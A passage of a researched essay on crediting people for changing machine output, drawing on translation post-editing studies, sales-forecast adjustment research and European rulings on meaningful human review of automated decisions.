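Both sides can also check the calculation. A column on payment published by the American Translators Association called edit distance probably "the most transparent measurement" available, compared with paying by time or assuming that every machine draft is worth a fixed percentage of a finished translation. Gabriel Fairman, chief executive of the translation software company wxrks, regards edit distance as just a way to measure work, like hours, and not as a cure for everything.

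There is evidence that worse drafts get more edits. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared three systems on English abstracts of research papers about language technology. Sixteen experts in the field and four translators and linguists corrected the French drafts, producing 337 edited texts. The experts' average edit rate rose from 13.8% on drafts from DeepL, the best system, to 24.4% on drafts from eTranslation, the worst. For the translators and linguists, it rose from 7.1% to 10.6%. Paying by edit distance would therefore have paid both groups more for correcting weaker drafts.

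But if pay had depended on the amount of editing, the experts would also have earned about twice as much as the translators for drafts from the same system. The amount of editing depended at least as much on who did it as on how bad the draft was. In 13 of the 337 cases, the post-editor changed nothing and so would have earned nothing, however long the checking took.

The number of edits is also only a rough measure of effort. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, give an example from a BBC page that promised to publish contributors' names "unless you ask us not to". The machine's Finnish draft read "except if you ask us to be", losing the negative. One student repaired the meaning by adding a word for "without publishing". Two others replaced the verb with "forbid" and rebuilt the clause. Koponen and Salmi could not tell which repair had taken more thought, but a translator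 paid by edit count would earn more for rebuilding the clause, and nothing for time spent looking up a term that turned out to be right.

### Needless edits without a reward

Professional guidance tells post-editors to change as little as they can. Koponen and Salmi based their students' instructions on the international standard ISO 18587, using its draft rules for light post-editing, which aims for an accurate, grammatical text without polishing the style. The students were to use as much of the machine's text as possible, check that nothing was missing or added, and restructure a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. Full post-editing aims for higher quality, but Nitzke and Gros (2020), in *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, gave student translators of dishwasher manuals and medical leaflets industry guidelines that still told them to keep as much of the machine's text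 as they could.

Post-editors often ignore this advice even when they gain nothing by doing so. The most detailed evidence is in de Almeida's *Translating the post-editor* (2013). She recorded 18 people, ten working into Brazilian Portuguese and eight into French, as they corrected 1,008 words of software documentation. They ranged from a novice to a translator with 30 years' experience. She paid them a standard hourly rate and told them not to make preferential changes, such as replacing a correct word with a synonym.

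De Almeida called a change essential if the sentence would otherwise have been ungrammatical or inaccurate, and preferential, much like a cosmetic edit, if the draft was already acceptable. Her participants made 2,650 essential changes and 813 preferential ones, and introduced 207 new errors. They missed 570 essential changes, roughly 18% of those the text needed. On average, each person made 45 preferential changes, or one for every 22 words of the text. If an agency had paid them a fixed sum per change, about 28% of the money would have gone on preferential changes and new errors.

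Koponen and Salmi found an even larger share of unnecessary edits among five translation students, who worked on a 385-word text without dictionaries or a time limit. Of the students' 679 edits, 271 (40%) were unnecessary. Most of these did no harm, but 36 turned a correct word into an error. The students also left 36 errors uncorrected, so by this count their unnecessary edits did as much damage as the errors they missed.

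About 84% of insertions were necessary, compared with only about 20% of changes to word order and 30% of deletions, yet TER gives them all the same weight. The proportions are partly specific to Finnish, which has a fairly free word order and often lets speakers drop pronouns, but they show that the number of edits can be a poor measure of their value.

People make these changes even when nobody rewards them, a habit Nitzke and Gros call over-editing. They describe a 2016 experiment by Mellinger and Shreve with translation memories, which are databases of sentences that people have already translated. Nine participants received some stored translations that fitted the new sentence perfectly and some that needed work. They were told to leave alone anything that did not need changing, but they changed 60% of the perfect translations and only 74% of the flawed ones. If any change to a flawed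 sentence counts as a catch, that gives a d′ of about 0.4, which means the participants were very poor at telling flawed translations from perfect ones. Mellinger and Shreve's explanation is that translators look for mistakes and tend to replace the translation on the screen with the version they have in mind.

Whether an edit is necessary or preferential is partly a matter of opinion. De Almeida classified the changes herself, and two other professionals checked about 5% of the segments. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests for AI systems, a native speaker picked out 30 machine translations as needing correction, but annotators who looked at them again judged 16 to be accurate already. An agency that tried to pay only for necessary edits would face many such disagreements and would have to pay someone to settle them.

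### Whether heavy editors miss more errors

The studies do not show that the people who make the most needless edits also miss the most errors. One might expect that pattern if needless edits displace checking.

In Koponen and Salmi's group, the students' edit rates ranged from 26% to 50%. The student who changed least had the highest proportion of edits that were both correct and necessary, but also accounted for more than half of the errors the group left unedited. Pay based on edit distance would have given this student the least money, which would have been partly fair given the missed errors.

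Minder and colleagues found something similar in the 24 texts that both groups had edited. The experts replaced correct wording with other correct wording 99 times, compared with 49 times for the translators. But the experts also corrected about 72% of the machine's errors, while the translators corrected only about 54%. The most likely reason is that the experts knew the subject and its French vocabulary, and many were editing abstracts of their own papers. Minder and colleagues also suggest that translators may be more used to the rule against unnecessary changes.

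De Almeida's figures for individual participants show that, among the ten people working into Portuguese, those who made more preferential changes tended to miss fewer errors (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Among the eight working into French, there was hardly any relationship (0.16). In both groups, people who made more preferential changes also tended to introduce more new errors, with correlations of about 0.6. One Brazilian made only nine preferential changes, missed 60 essential ones and introduced seven errors, while another made 64 preferential changes, missed 14 essential ones and introduced 22 errors.

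At least in the Portuguese group, this looks like a difference in how readily people change text, since they caught more errors and also spoiled more correct text. Time spent could also explain it, since the slower Portuguese post-editors missed fewer errors, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.73. With so few people, any of these figures could be largely due to chance.

They also give little evidence of what a payment would do. A thorough translator may both fiddle with the wording and catch errors because they read every line with care. Paying by the edit could produce more fiddling without making anyone more thorough. The fiddling may also take time. Koponen and Salmi cite a study in which three trainees, looking back on their post-editing, reported spending much of their time on unnecessary changes of style.

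### Better drafts and lower pay

The incentive to make needless edits grows as drafts improve. Suppose a post-editor earns ten cents per edit on a 1,000-word job, needs 45 minutes to check the text against the original, and takes ten seconds over each edit. A draft that needs 200 edits takes 78 minutes and pays €20, or about €15 an hour. A better draft that needs only 50 edits takes 53 minutes and pays €5, or less than €6 an hour. De Almeida's participants also averaged 78 minutes and about 200 changes each on a text of nearly the same length, but the split between checking and typing time in this example is invented.

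The post-editor can get back to €15 an hour by swapping 150 synonyms. Each swap takes ten seconds and pays ten cents, or €36 an hour, and can be made without looking at the original. An agency could add a fixed fee of €10 for checking the job, which would raise the honest post-editor's earnings on the better draft to about €17 an hour. That would be fairer, but each swap would still pay ten cents.

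A low number of edits does not always mean that the draft was good. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, translate the same 594-word newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt only asked for a translation, while the other asked for varied, natural French that did not copy English sentence structures. Twelve master's students then post-edited the translations in class, six on each version. Those who had the more idiomatic draft seemed to make fewer edits, leave more of the machine's errors uncorrected and make fewer successful corrections.

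This result is tentative because the study used a single text and six students per draft. But it fits older research that Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite, in which students missed about half of the machine's errors and paid little attention to the original unless they had to read it first. Edit-distance pay is lowest on fluent drafts like these, where comparing the translation with the original matters most.

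Language models can also do the editing. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), several models revised translations drafted by people. The Gemma-4 models left 6–8% of the drafts unchanged and the Qwen3 models only 1–3%, far fewer than a human post-editor did. The models were not paid, so over-editing is evidently not just a response to money. A translator paid by edit distance could easily cheat by running the agency's draft through a second model, which would make plenty of changes in seconds. The edit count would then no longer measure anyone's effort.

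### The missing comparison between pay schemes

No study appears to have given the same drafts to translators on different pay schemes and compared their edits and the errors they left. The claim that edit-distance pay causes needless edits is therefore based on the incentive itself and on warnings from people in the trade. GALA gives no data to support its warning. wxrks also expects some translators to over-edit to earn more, but says others may skip necessary changes to save time and make sure they get paid.

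De Almeida's participants were paid by the hour, so their rate of preferential changes provides a baseline. An agency that pays by edit distance and finds the same rate among its own translators could not attribute it to the pay scheme. Comparing agencies would not isolate the effect of pay, because those that pay by edit distance may use different translation systems or send out different kinds of text.

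The effect may be small in practice. Translators depend on repeat work, and an agency that compares a few drafts with the finished versions will soon notice someone who keeps making needless changes, such as "each" to "every". An agency that trains its own system on the finished translations has another reason to look for such changes. Still, a reviewer who samples only the changes will miss the errors that a translator left alone.

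Hourly pay would remove the reward for rewording, and it would pay translators for careful checking even when they change nothing, so it is the closest of the common schemes to review credit. According to GALA, tracking the time spent on each segment seems the ideal way to measure productivity. Few agencies do it, partly because they would have to decide whether pauses and research count as working time, and partly because translators may find the tracking intrusive. Time tracking also cannot distinguish a translator who is comparing a sentence with the original from one who has left it open on the screen.

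## Sales forecasting: planners who adjust the computer's numbers

A company that forecasts its sales finds out which of its planners' changes were worth making, because the sales figures come in a few weeks later and anyone can compare them with the computer's forecast and the planner's version. A translation agency rarely learns this about a post-editor's changes. Sales forecasting is not a clear case of edit credit, since companies have no obvious reason to pay planners for each change. But it shows how often people improve a computer's output by changing it, and why they make small changes when no rule rewards them.

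### How to score a change

Manufacturers and retailers need a forecast for every product they stock. The first version usually comes from a statistical method that works from the product's own past sales. A common one, exponential smoothing, moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast)

If α is 0.2, the old forecast was 600 units and the company sold 650, the new forecast is 610. The method takes no account of next month's price cut. Planners therefore look over the forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production, and change the ones they think are wrong. When the sales figures arrive, the company can work out how much each change reduced the error:

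value added = |system forecast − sales| − |final forecast − sales|

Forecasters call this forecast value added. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, keeps every version of each forecast so that a company can calculate it.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a planner who raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 when sales turn out to be 580. That change scores −50, which is the original error of 20 minus the new error of 70. Lowering the forecast to 590 would have scored +10. Unlike edit distance, this measure can penalize a needless change. But a planner who checks a forecast and leaves it alone scores zero, the same as one who never looked at it.

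### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

The standard study of these changes is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). It covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, along with the sales that followed. The detailed figures below come from the same researchers' working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

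| Company | Forecasts | Share that planners changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer (two product groups) | 55,740 | 14% and 8% |

The retailer's planners may have adjusted less because they had little time, not because they were more restrained. According to Fildes and Goodwin, four people there had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. In a 40-hour week, that allows about 22 seconds for each. The pharmaceutical company, by contrast, held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of its managers' time.

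The next table gives the percentage error (the gap between forecast and sales as a share of sales) before and after the planners' changes. The averages leave out the most extreme cases.

| Changes | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
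| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward changes improved forecasts everywhere. The manufacturers' upward changes improved the median forecast but made the average worse, because a few of them were badly wrong. Overall, Fildes and Goodwin put the manufacturers' gain from changes in both directions at a modest 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, which they blame on optimism about promotions and price cuts. They calculate that banning only the upward changes would have raised the gain to more than 20 points.

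The retailer's figures look worse than they should because its planners often estimated how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, and called that a forecast. That amount is higher than the sales they expected. Comparing a change with the outcome is a fair test only if the person who made the change was trying to predict that outcome.

### Large changes and small ones

Fildes and colleagues concluded in 2009 that larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. The working paper shows part of the reason. When the researchers split the manufacturers' changes at the median size, the larger upward changes were in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller ones 55%, little better than chance. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%.

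Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners tend to make large changes only when they have good information, because a planner who doubles a forecast and gets it wrong will have to explain it to senior managers. They make small changes as tweaks, or to hedge when they are unsure. If this is right, telling planners to make bigger changes would not help, because the size of a change reflects what they know.

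In the working paper, blocking small changes made forecasts less accurate on average. On data held back for testing, cancelling the smaller half of the manufacturers' downward changes raised the average error from 29.8% to 36.0%. Many of those changes were in the right direction but too small. Cancelling the smaller half of the upward changes also raised the average error, from 42.5% to 45.1%, although the median error fell a little.

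The smaller half of the changes covers a wide range of sizes, though. The manufacturers' median upward change was about 20% and their median downward change about 14%, so the test cancelled many changes that were more than cosmetic. It is weak evidence about tweaks of 1% or 2%, which can do little to help or harm accuracy. Their main drawback is the time planners spend making them.

Some of the planners also had good reason to distrust the computer. At the food company and the retailer, the system's forecasts compared badly with simply repeating the last period's sales figure. The food company's planners changed 92% of their forecasts, and some of those changes probably corrected poor forecasts by the system.

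### Changes to AI forecasts

Newer forecasting systems can account for prices, promotions and weather, which leaves planners with less to add. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts made for a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners often made large upward changes, which were often inaccurate. Their large downward changes were generally more accurate but less common. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

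The pattern is similar in older and newer data. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues.

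Planners do seem to notice when a system gets better. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) draw on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI one. People made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. They also reacted more strongly to a poor forecast if they believed it came from AI, even when both systems performed equally well. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

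This is mildly reassuring about edit credit. Planners whose pay does not depend on making changes appear to make smaller ones when the computer's forecasts need less work. Translators paid by how much they edit would lose money if they did the same. But nobody has compared the two groups directly, and a smaller adjustment may still be unnecessary.

### The wish for some control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best evidence that people value small changes for their own sake. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than a person would. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether letting people alter the algorithm's output would reduce this reluctance.

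In the first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use the forecasts of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, 32% chose the model. When people could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

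The second experiment, with 816 online workers, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. When they could make no changes, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% with a limit of either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of 2 percentiles makes very little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, yet that limit attracted almost as many people as a limit of 10. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome and did not much mind how little.

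People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average. A record of their work would have contained many small edits, even though they were paid only for accuracy. Some may have believed that each edit helped, so a desire for control may not have been their only motive. As with over-editing in translation, people would still make some of these edits without credit for editing.

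People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, participants were offered forecasts from either the model or another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%.

Allowing small edits helped in these experiments because it made people more willing to use a model that forecast better than they did. People who could make limited changes forecast more accurately than people who had to choose between the unaltered model and their own forecasts, because so many of the latter chose their own. This benefit depends on people being free to refuse the model. In the first round of a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made some participants use the model unaltered. These participants were less satisfied than those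 who could make changes, but they were no less accurate than those who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and more accurate than those who could change them freely. An employee who has to work with an AI draft is more like these participants, so allowing token changes might improve morale without improving the work.

The third experiment also gives a reason to let people make changes at first. In its second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. This may be partly because only people who made changes had seen how their own judgement performed.

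The participants were students and online workers, and had no information the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. They also say that letting people make large changes may improve accuracy when they know something the algorithm does not.

### Why planners make small changes

Professional planners have several other reasons to adjust a forecast. One is that people readily find explanations for random movements in a sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin describe planners who attributed a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, then explained why the same customers had not done so a year earlier. The working paper cites a 1995 laboratory study in which people kept making harmful adjustments even though the screen showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Planners who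 respond to noise this way are trying to correct the forecast and may be checking it conscientiously.

Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, add that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change to the next one. Office politics also affects forecasts. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, describes salespeople who lower a forecast to beat their targets and earn a bonus, and others who raise it so that the factory will make more stock. These salespeople benefit from moving the forecast in a particular direction, which differs from getting credit for making any change at all.

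It is plausible that planners feel expected to show involvement, but there is very little evidence for it. Fildes and Goodwin write that some planners seemed to be leaving a "calling card" to show that they were still doing their job. They also report a consultant's observation that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then approve the rest with little scrutiny once they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

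If the consultant is right, the meeting creates an informal edit credit, because a meeting that changes nothing looks like a waste of time. But tiredness alone could produce the same pattern, and so could an agenda that puts the most important products first, as Fildes and Goodwin recommend. A company could test the idea by shuffling the order of products at each meeting and telling some groups beforehand that leaving every forecast alone would be a good result. If the need to justify the meeting causes the early changes, those groups should make fewer of them, whereas tiredness would affect all the groups.

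### What a ban would lose

Despite these results, a company can profit from letting planners make changes. The best evidence is a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025). For some products, an algorithm set the stock levels by itself, while for others the chain's merchants could override the forecasts that the algorithm used. Letting the merchants intervene raised profits by 4.92% on average.

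Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix to Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Overrides cut the average squared error of the forecasts by about 60% for growing products but made almost no difference for established ones. A plausible reason is that growing products have less useful sales history for an algorithm to learn from. About 97% of the extra profit came from the 20% of products with the highest gross margins, and overrides reduced profits on some low-margin products.

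Among established products, the merchants overrode the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins, where overriding raised profits, and 79% of those with low margins, where it had no clear effect. Someone who judged the merchants' contribution by their override rate would have rated the two groups about the same.

The appendix also explains how a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the final error is

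var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Every set of changes adds variance, var(η). To reduce the total, the changes must offset the algorithm's errors enough for the last term to outweigh var(η). In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, so they helped overall. A merchant with real but weak information could easily have made the forecasts worse by moving them too far.

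Other experiments suggest that human changes help more in some conditions than in others. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people improved AI forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low, and helped least when they were short-range and uncertainty was high. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved on a language model's stock recommendations, often by stepping in right after a sudden rise in demand. They also increased orders when the model had failed to detect that an earlier delivery would never arrive.

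These findings suggest that the limits that worked for Dietvorst and colleagues would not suit planners. A cap on the size of changes would allow small, needless changes but block the large corrections that planners make when they know something important. The textbook chapter describes a more promising method, in which planners can only report that a special event such as a promotion is coming, and an algorithm estimates its effect from past data. The chapter reports that this worked surprisingly well in a large retail business. The company still uses the planners' knowledge, but they can't change the forecast themselves. Planners might still resent losing control over the forecast, as the participants in the experiments did.

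### Adjusting, checking and other kinds of work

The companies' records show whether a planner changed a forecast but not whether anyone checked it. The retailer's planners cannot have looked closely at most of the forecasts they left alone, while a manufacturer's managers may have discussed a product for ten minutes before agreeing with the computer, but the records show only that the forecasts were unchanged. *Phorecaster365* recommends that a trial of such a system also measure the time people spend on review. It warns against ranking reviewers by their results, because a company may give some people the hardest cases.

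The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unchanged had a median error of 13.6%, which was lower than the median error of the forecasts they changed, both before and after the change. A few of the unchanged forecasts were badly wrong, but the lower median suggests that the planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to leave alone, although stable products may simply be easier to forecast and attract less attention.

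A planner cannot look up next month's sales, and can check only whether the system has the right data and has accounted for known events. A reviewer can compare a financial summary with the accounts, and a programmer can run the code. Checking should therefore be more valuable for text and code than for forecasts, and more would be lost if people made small edits instead of checking.

The finding about small changes does not apply to text or code. Halving a change to a forecast halves its effect on the number, but restoring one missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The motives probably apply better, since people who want some control over a forecast may well want some control over a paragraph, but these experiments did not test that.

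Sales figures eventually show which of a forecaster's changes were bad, an advantage that most reviewers of text lack. Even so, the four companies learned little from these bad changes. The working paper found that their software gave planners no clear view of past errors and no reliable way to tell whether their changes had helped. Planners who recorded their reasons in the notes feature could not later use those notes to explain what they had done. An editor who rewords a correct paragraph usually gets no feedback, so is even less likely to find out that the change was unnecessary.

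## Automated decisions: proving that a human was really involved

European organisations often have to show that a person took part when software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or unemployment support, because stricter rules apply to decisions a computer makes alone. But an official who checks the software's recommendation carefully and agrees with it leaves much the same record as one who agrees without looking, so regulators and judges have had to work out how to tell them apart.

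### Decisions made by a computer alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan would normally qualify, while a film recommendation would not. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Those that rely on a contract or consent must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

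The word "solely" gives companies a reason to involve a person in decisions. A bank whose software rejects loan applications by itself needs one of these exceptions, but Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee really makes the decision with the software's help. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so a bank that says its employees decide should be able to prove it.

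Whether this amounts to edit credit depends on what regulators accept as proof. If they want to see decisions that employees changed, an override helps the bank more than a confirmed decision does. If they want evidence of careful checking, the bank gets review credit. If they only require an employee with the power to reject the software's answer, the bank benefits even if that employee never opens a file.

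### What regulators and judges have looked for

The EU's national data protection regulators issued joint guidelines on Article 22 in February 2018. They warned that organisations could not avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. Oversight had to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer had to consider all the relevant data and have "the authority and competence to change the decision". The regulators did not require reviewers to change any particular number of decisions.

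In one example, the regulators treated a decision as fully automated when someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result". Taken literally, this would also cover a reviewer who checks a correct decision and confirms it. The regulators probably meant people who could not or would not change anything, but a nervous compliance officer might conclude that it is safer to have some changes on record.

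In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to human reviewers in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It said that its specialist staff investigated such cases and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that the human involvement in several of these decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. In the Ola case, the judges also applied Article 22 to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola's software assigned to drivers.

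Two signatures did not prove that Uber's staff had really reviewed the software's result, because they showed only that two people had approved it. Evidence of what the staff had looked at, and of why they were able to judge it, would have been more useful. The judges did not decide these cases by counting how often staff had disagreed with the software.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice took into account how often banks followed an automated score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score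 was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to the bank, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

Near-total agreement with the software therefore counted against the claim that humans decided. The judges did not ask whether the scores were accurate, and did not need to, because Article 22 concerns who makes a decision, not whether it is right. But sensible bankers would also follow a very accurate score nearly every time. A bank that wanted to show it did not rely heavily on the score could tell its staff to depart from it more often, whether or not this improved its lending. There seems to be no evidence that banks have done this.

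### The UK's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act sets no test based on overrides. Ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

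These changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described them as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). British companies may now automate many significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them object, appeal and ask for a human to step in. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records (Wiggin, *Automated decision making*).

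Companies now have less to gain from claiming that a human was involved. A company that used to employ token reviewers to avoid a ban can now automate openly and spend the money on handling appeals. It still has some reason to claim human involvement, because the safeguards don't apply to decisions in which a human was meaningfully involved.

The newest official guidance is the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft that the regulator opened for consultation on 31 March. The ICO published a report on recruitment the same day. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the regulator had spoken to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* says that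 a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. It also calls for "active and genuine" involvement, which is harder to prove than authority. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Older ICO guidance on AI and data protection, first published in 2020, links overrides more directly to proof of human involvement. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Constant agreement is therefore suspicious, but a careful reviewer who changes nothing can dispel the suspicion by showing how they assessed the outputs.

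The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly wants organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design their oversight accordingly. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and be made aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum number of reversals.

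| Text or ruling | What it asks of the human | How overrides count |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 EU guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all relevant data | None required |
| Amsterdam rulings, 2023 | Relevant knowledge and a real part in the decision | Not the test |
| SCHUFA judgment, 2023 | No heavy reliance on the score | Almost never departing from the score suggests automation |
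| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Meaningful involvement | Not mentioned |
| ICO's AI guidance, 2020 | Genuine assessment that reviewers can demonstrate | Constant agreement is suspicious without that proof |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to override and awareness of automation bias | None required |

None of these texts gives an organisation automatic credit for overriding. The pressure to override is indirect and comes from treating a lack of overrides as a warning sign. Most of the texts require that a human have the power to override, which is necessary for real oversight but is little evidence that anyone used it sensibly.

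### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The number of overrides doesn't show whether a reviewer checked the files. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. One reviewer checks the files and overrides 50 decisions, of which 45 were wrong. Another overrides 50 at random. Since one decision in 20 is wrong, the second reviewer would, on average, catch two or three errors and reverse about 47 correct decisions.

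| Reviewer | AI errors | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the files | 50 | 5% | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 95 |
| Approves everything unread | 50 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks a more accurate system | 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the override rates could not tell the first two reviewers apart, although one cut wrong decisions by four-fifths and the other nearly doubled them. The auditor would probably be most suspicious of the last two, and would be right about one of them, but the other caught every error.

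The general formula shows why. If e is the share of AI decisions that are wrong, H the share of errors the reviewer catches and F the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses, then

override rate = eH + (1 − e)F

One known number cannot settle three unknown ones.

An override rate becomes informative when someone has measured the AI's error rate separately. Reviewers cannot correct more wrong decisions than they override. If an independent check finds that 5% of the AI's decisions are wrong and reviewers override only 1%, then at least 4% of all decisions are still wrong after review. The comparison cannot show that a higher override rate is good, because reviewers may have overridden correct decisions.

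Rechecking some of the accepted decisions would also help distinguish an accurate system from an inattentive reviewer. If an auditor rechecks 300 randomly chosen accepted decisions and finds no errors, the auditor can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of all accepted decisions are wrong. That would be good evidence that the outcomes are sound, but the reason might be the AI's accuracy and not the reviewer's care. To test the reviewer, the auditor would need cases in which the AI was wrong, including errors planted for the purpose.

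A European Commission study summarised by the EDPS suggests that people's overrides may not target unfair recommendations. Its experiments involved 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer whose staff behave this way could report many overrides without having corrected much discrimination.

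### Override rates in public agencies

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that victims of domestic violence will be attacked again. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. They departed from it in the other 5%, the same rate as the first two reviewers in the table. The EDPS acknowledges that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves, which the figure alone can't resolve.

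Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third profile had no right to the regular employment programmes. The program scored the answers to 24 questions from 0 to 8 points each and recommended a profile. Clerks made the final decision but changed fewer than 4% of the recommended profiles.

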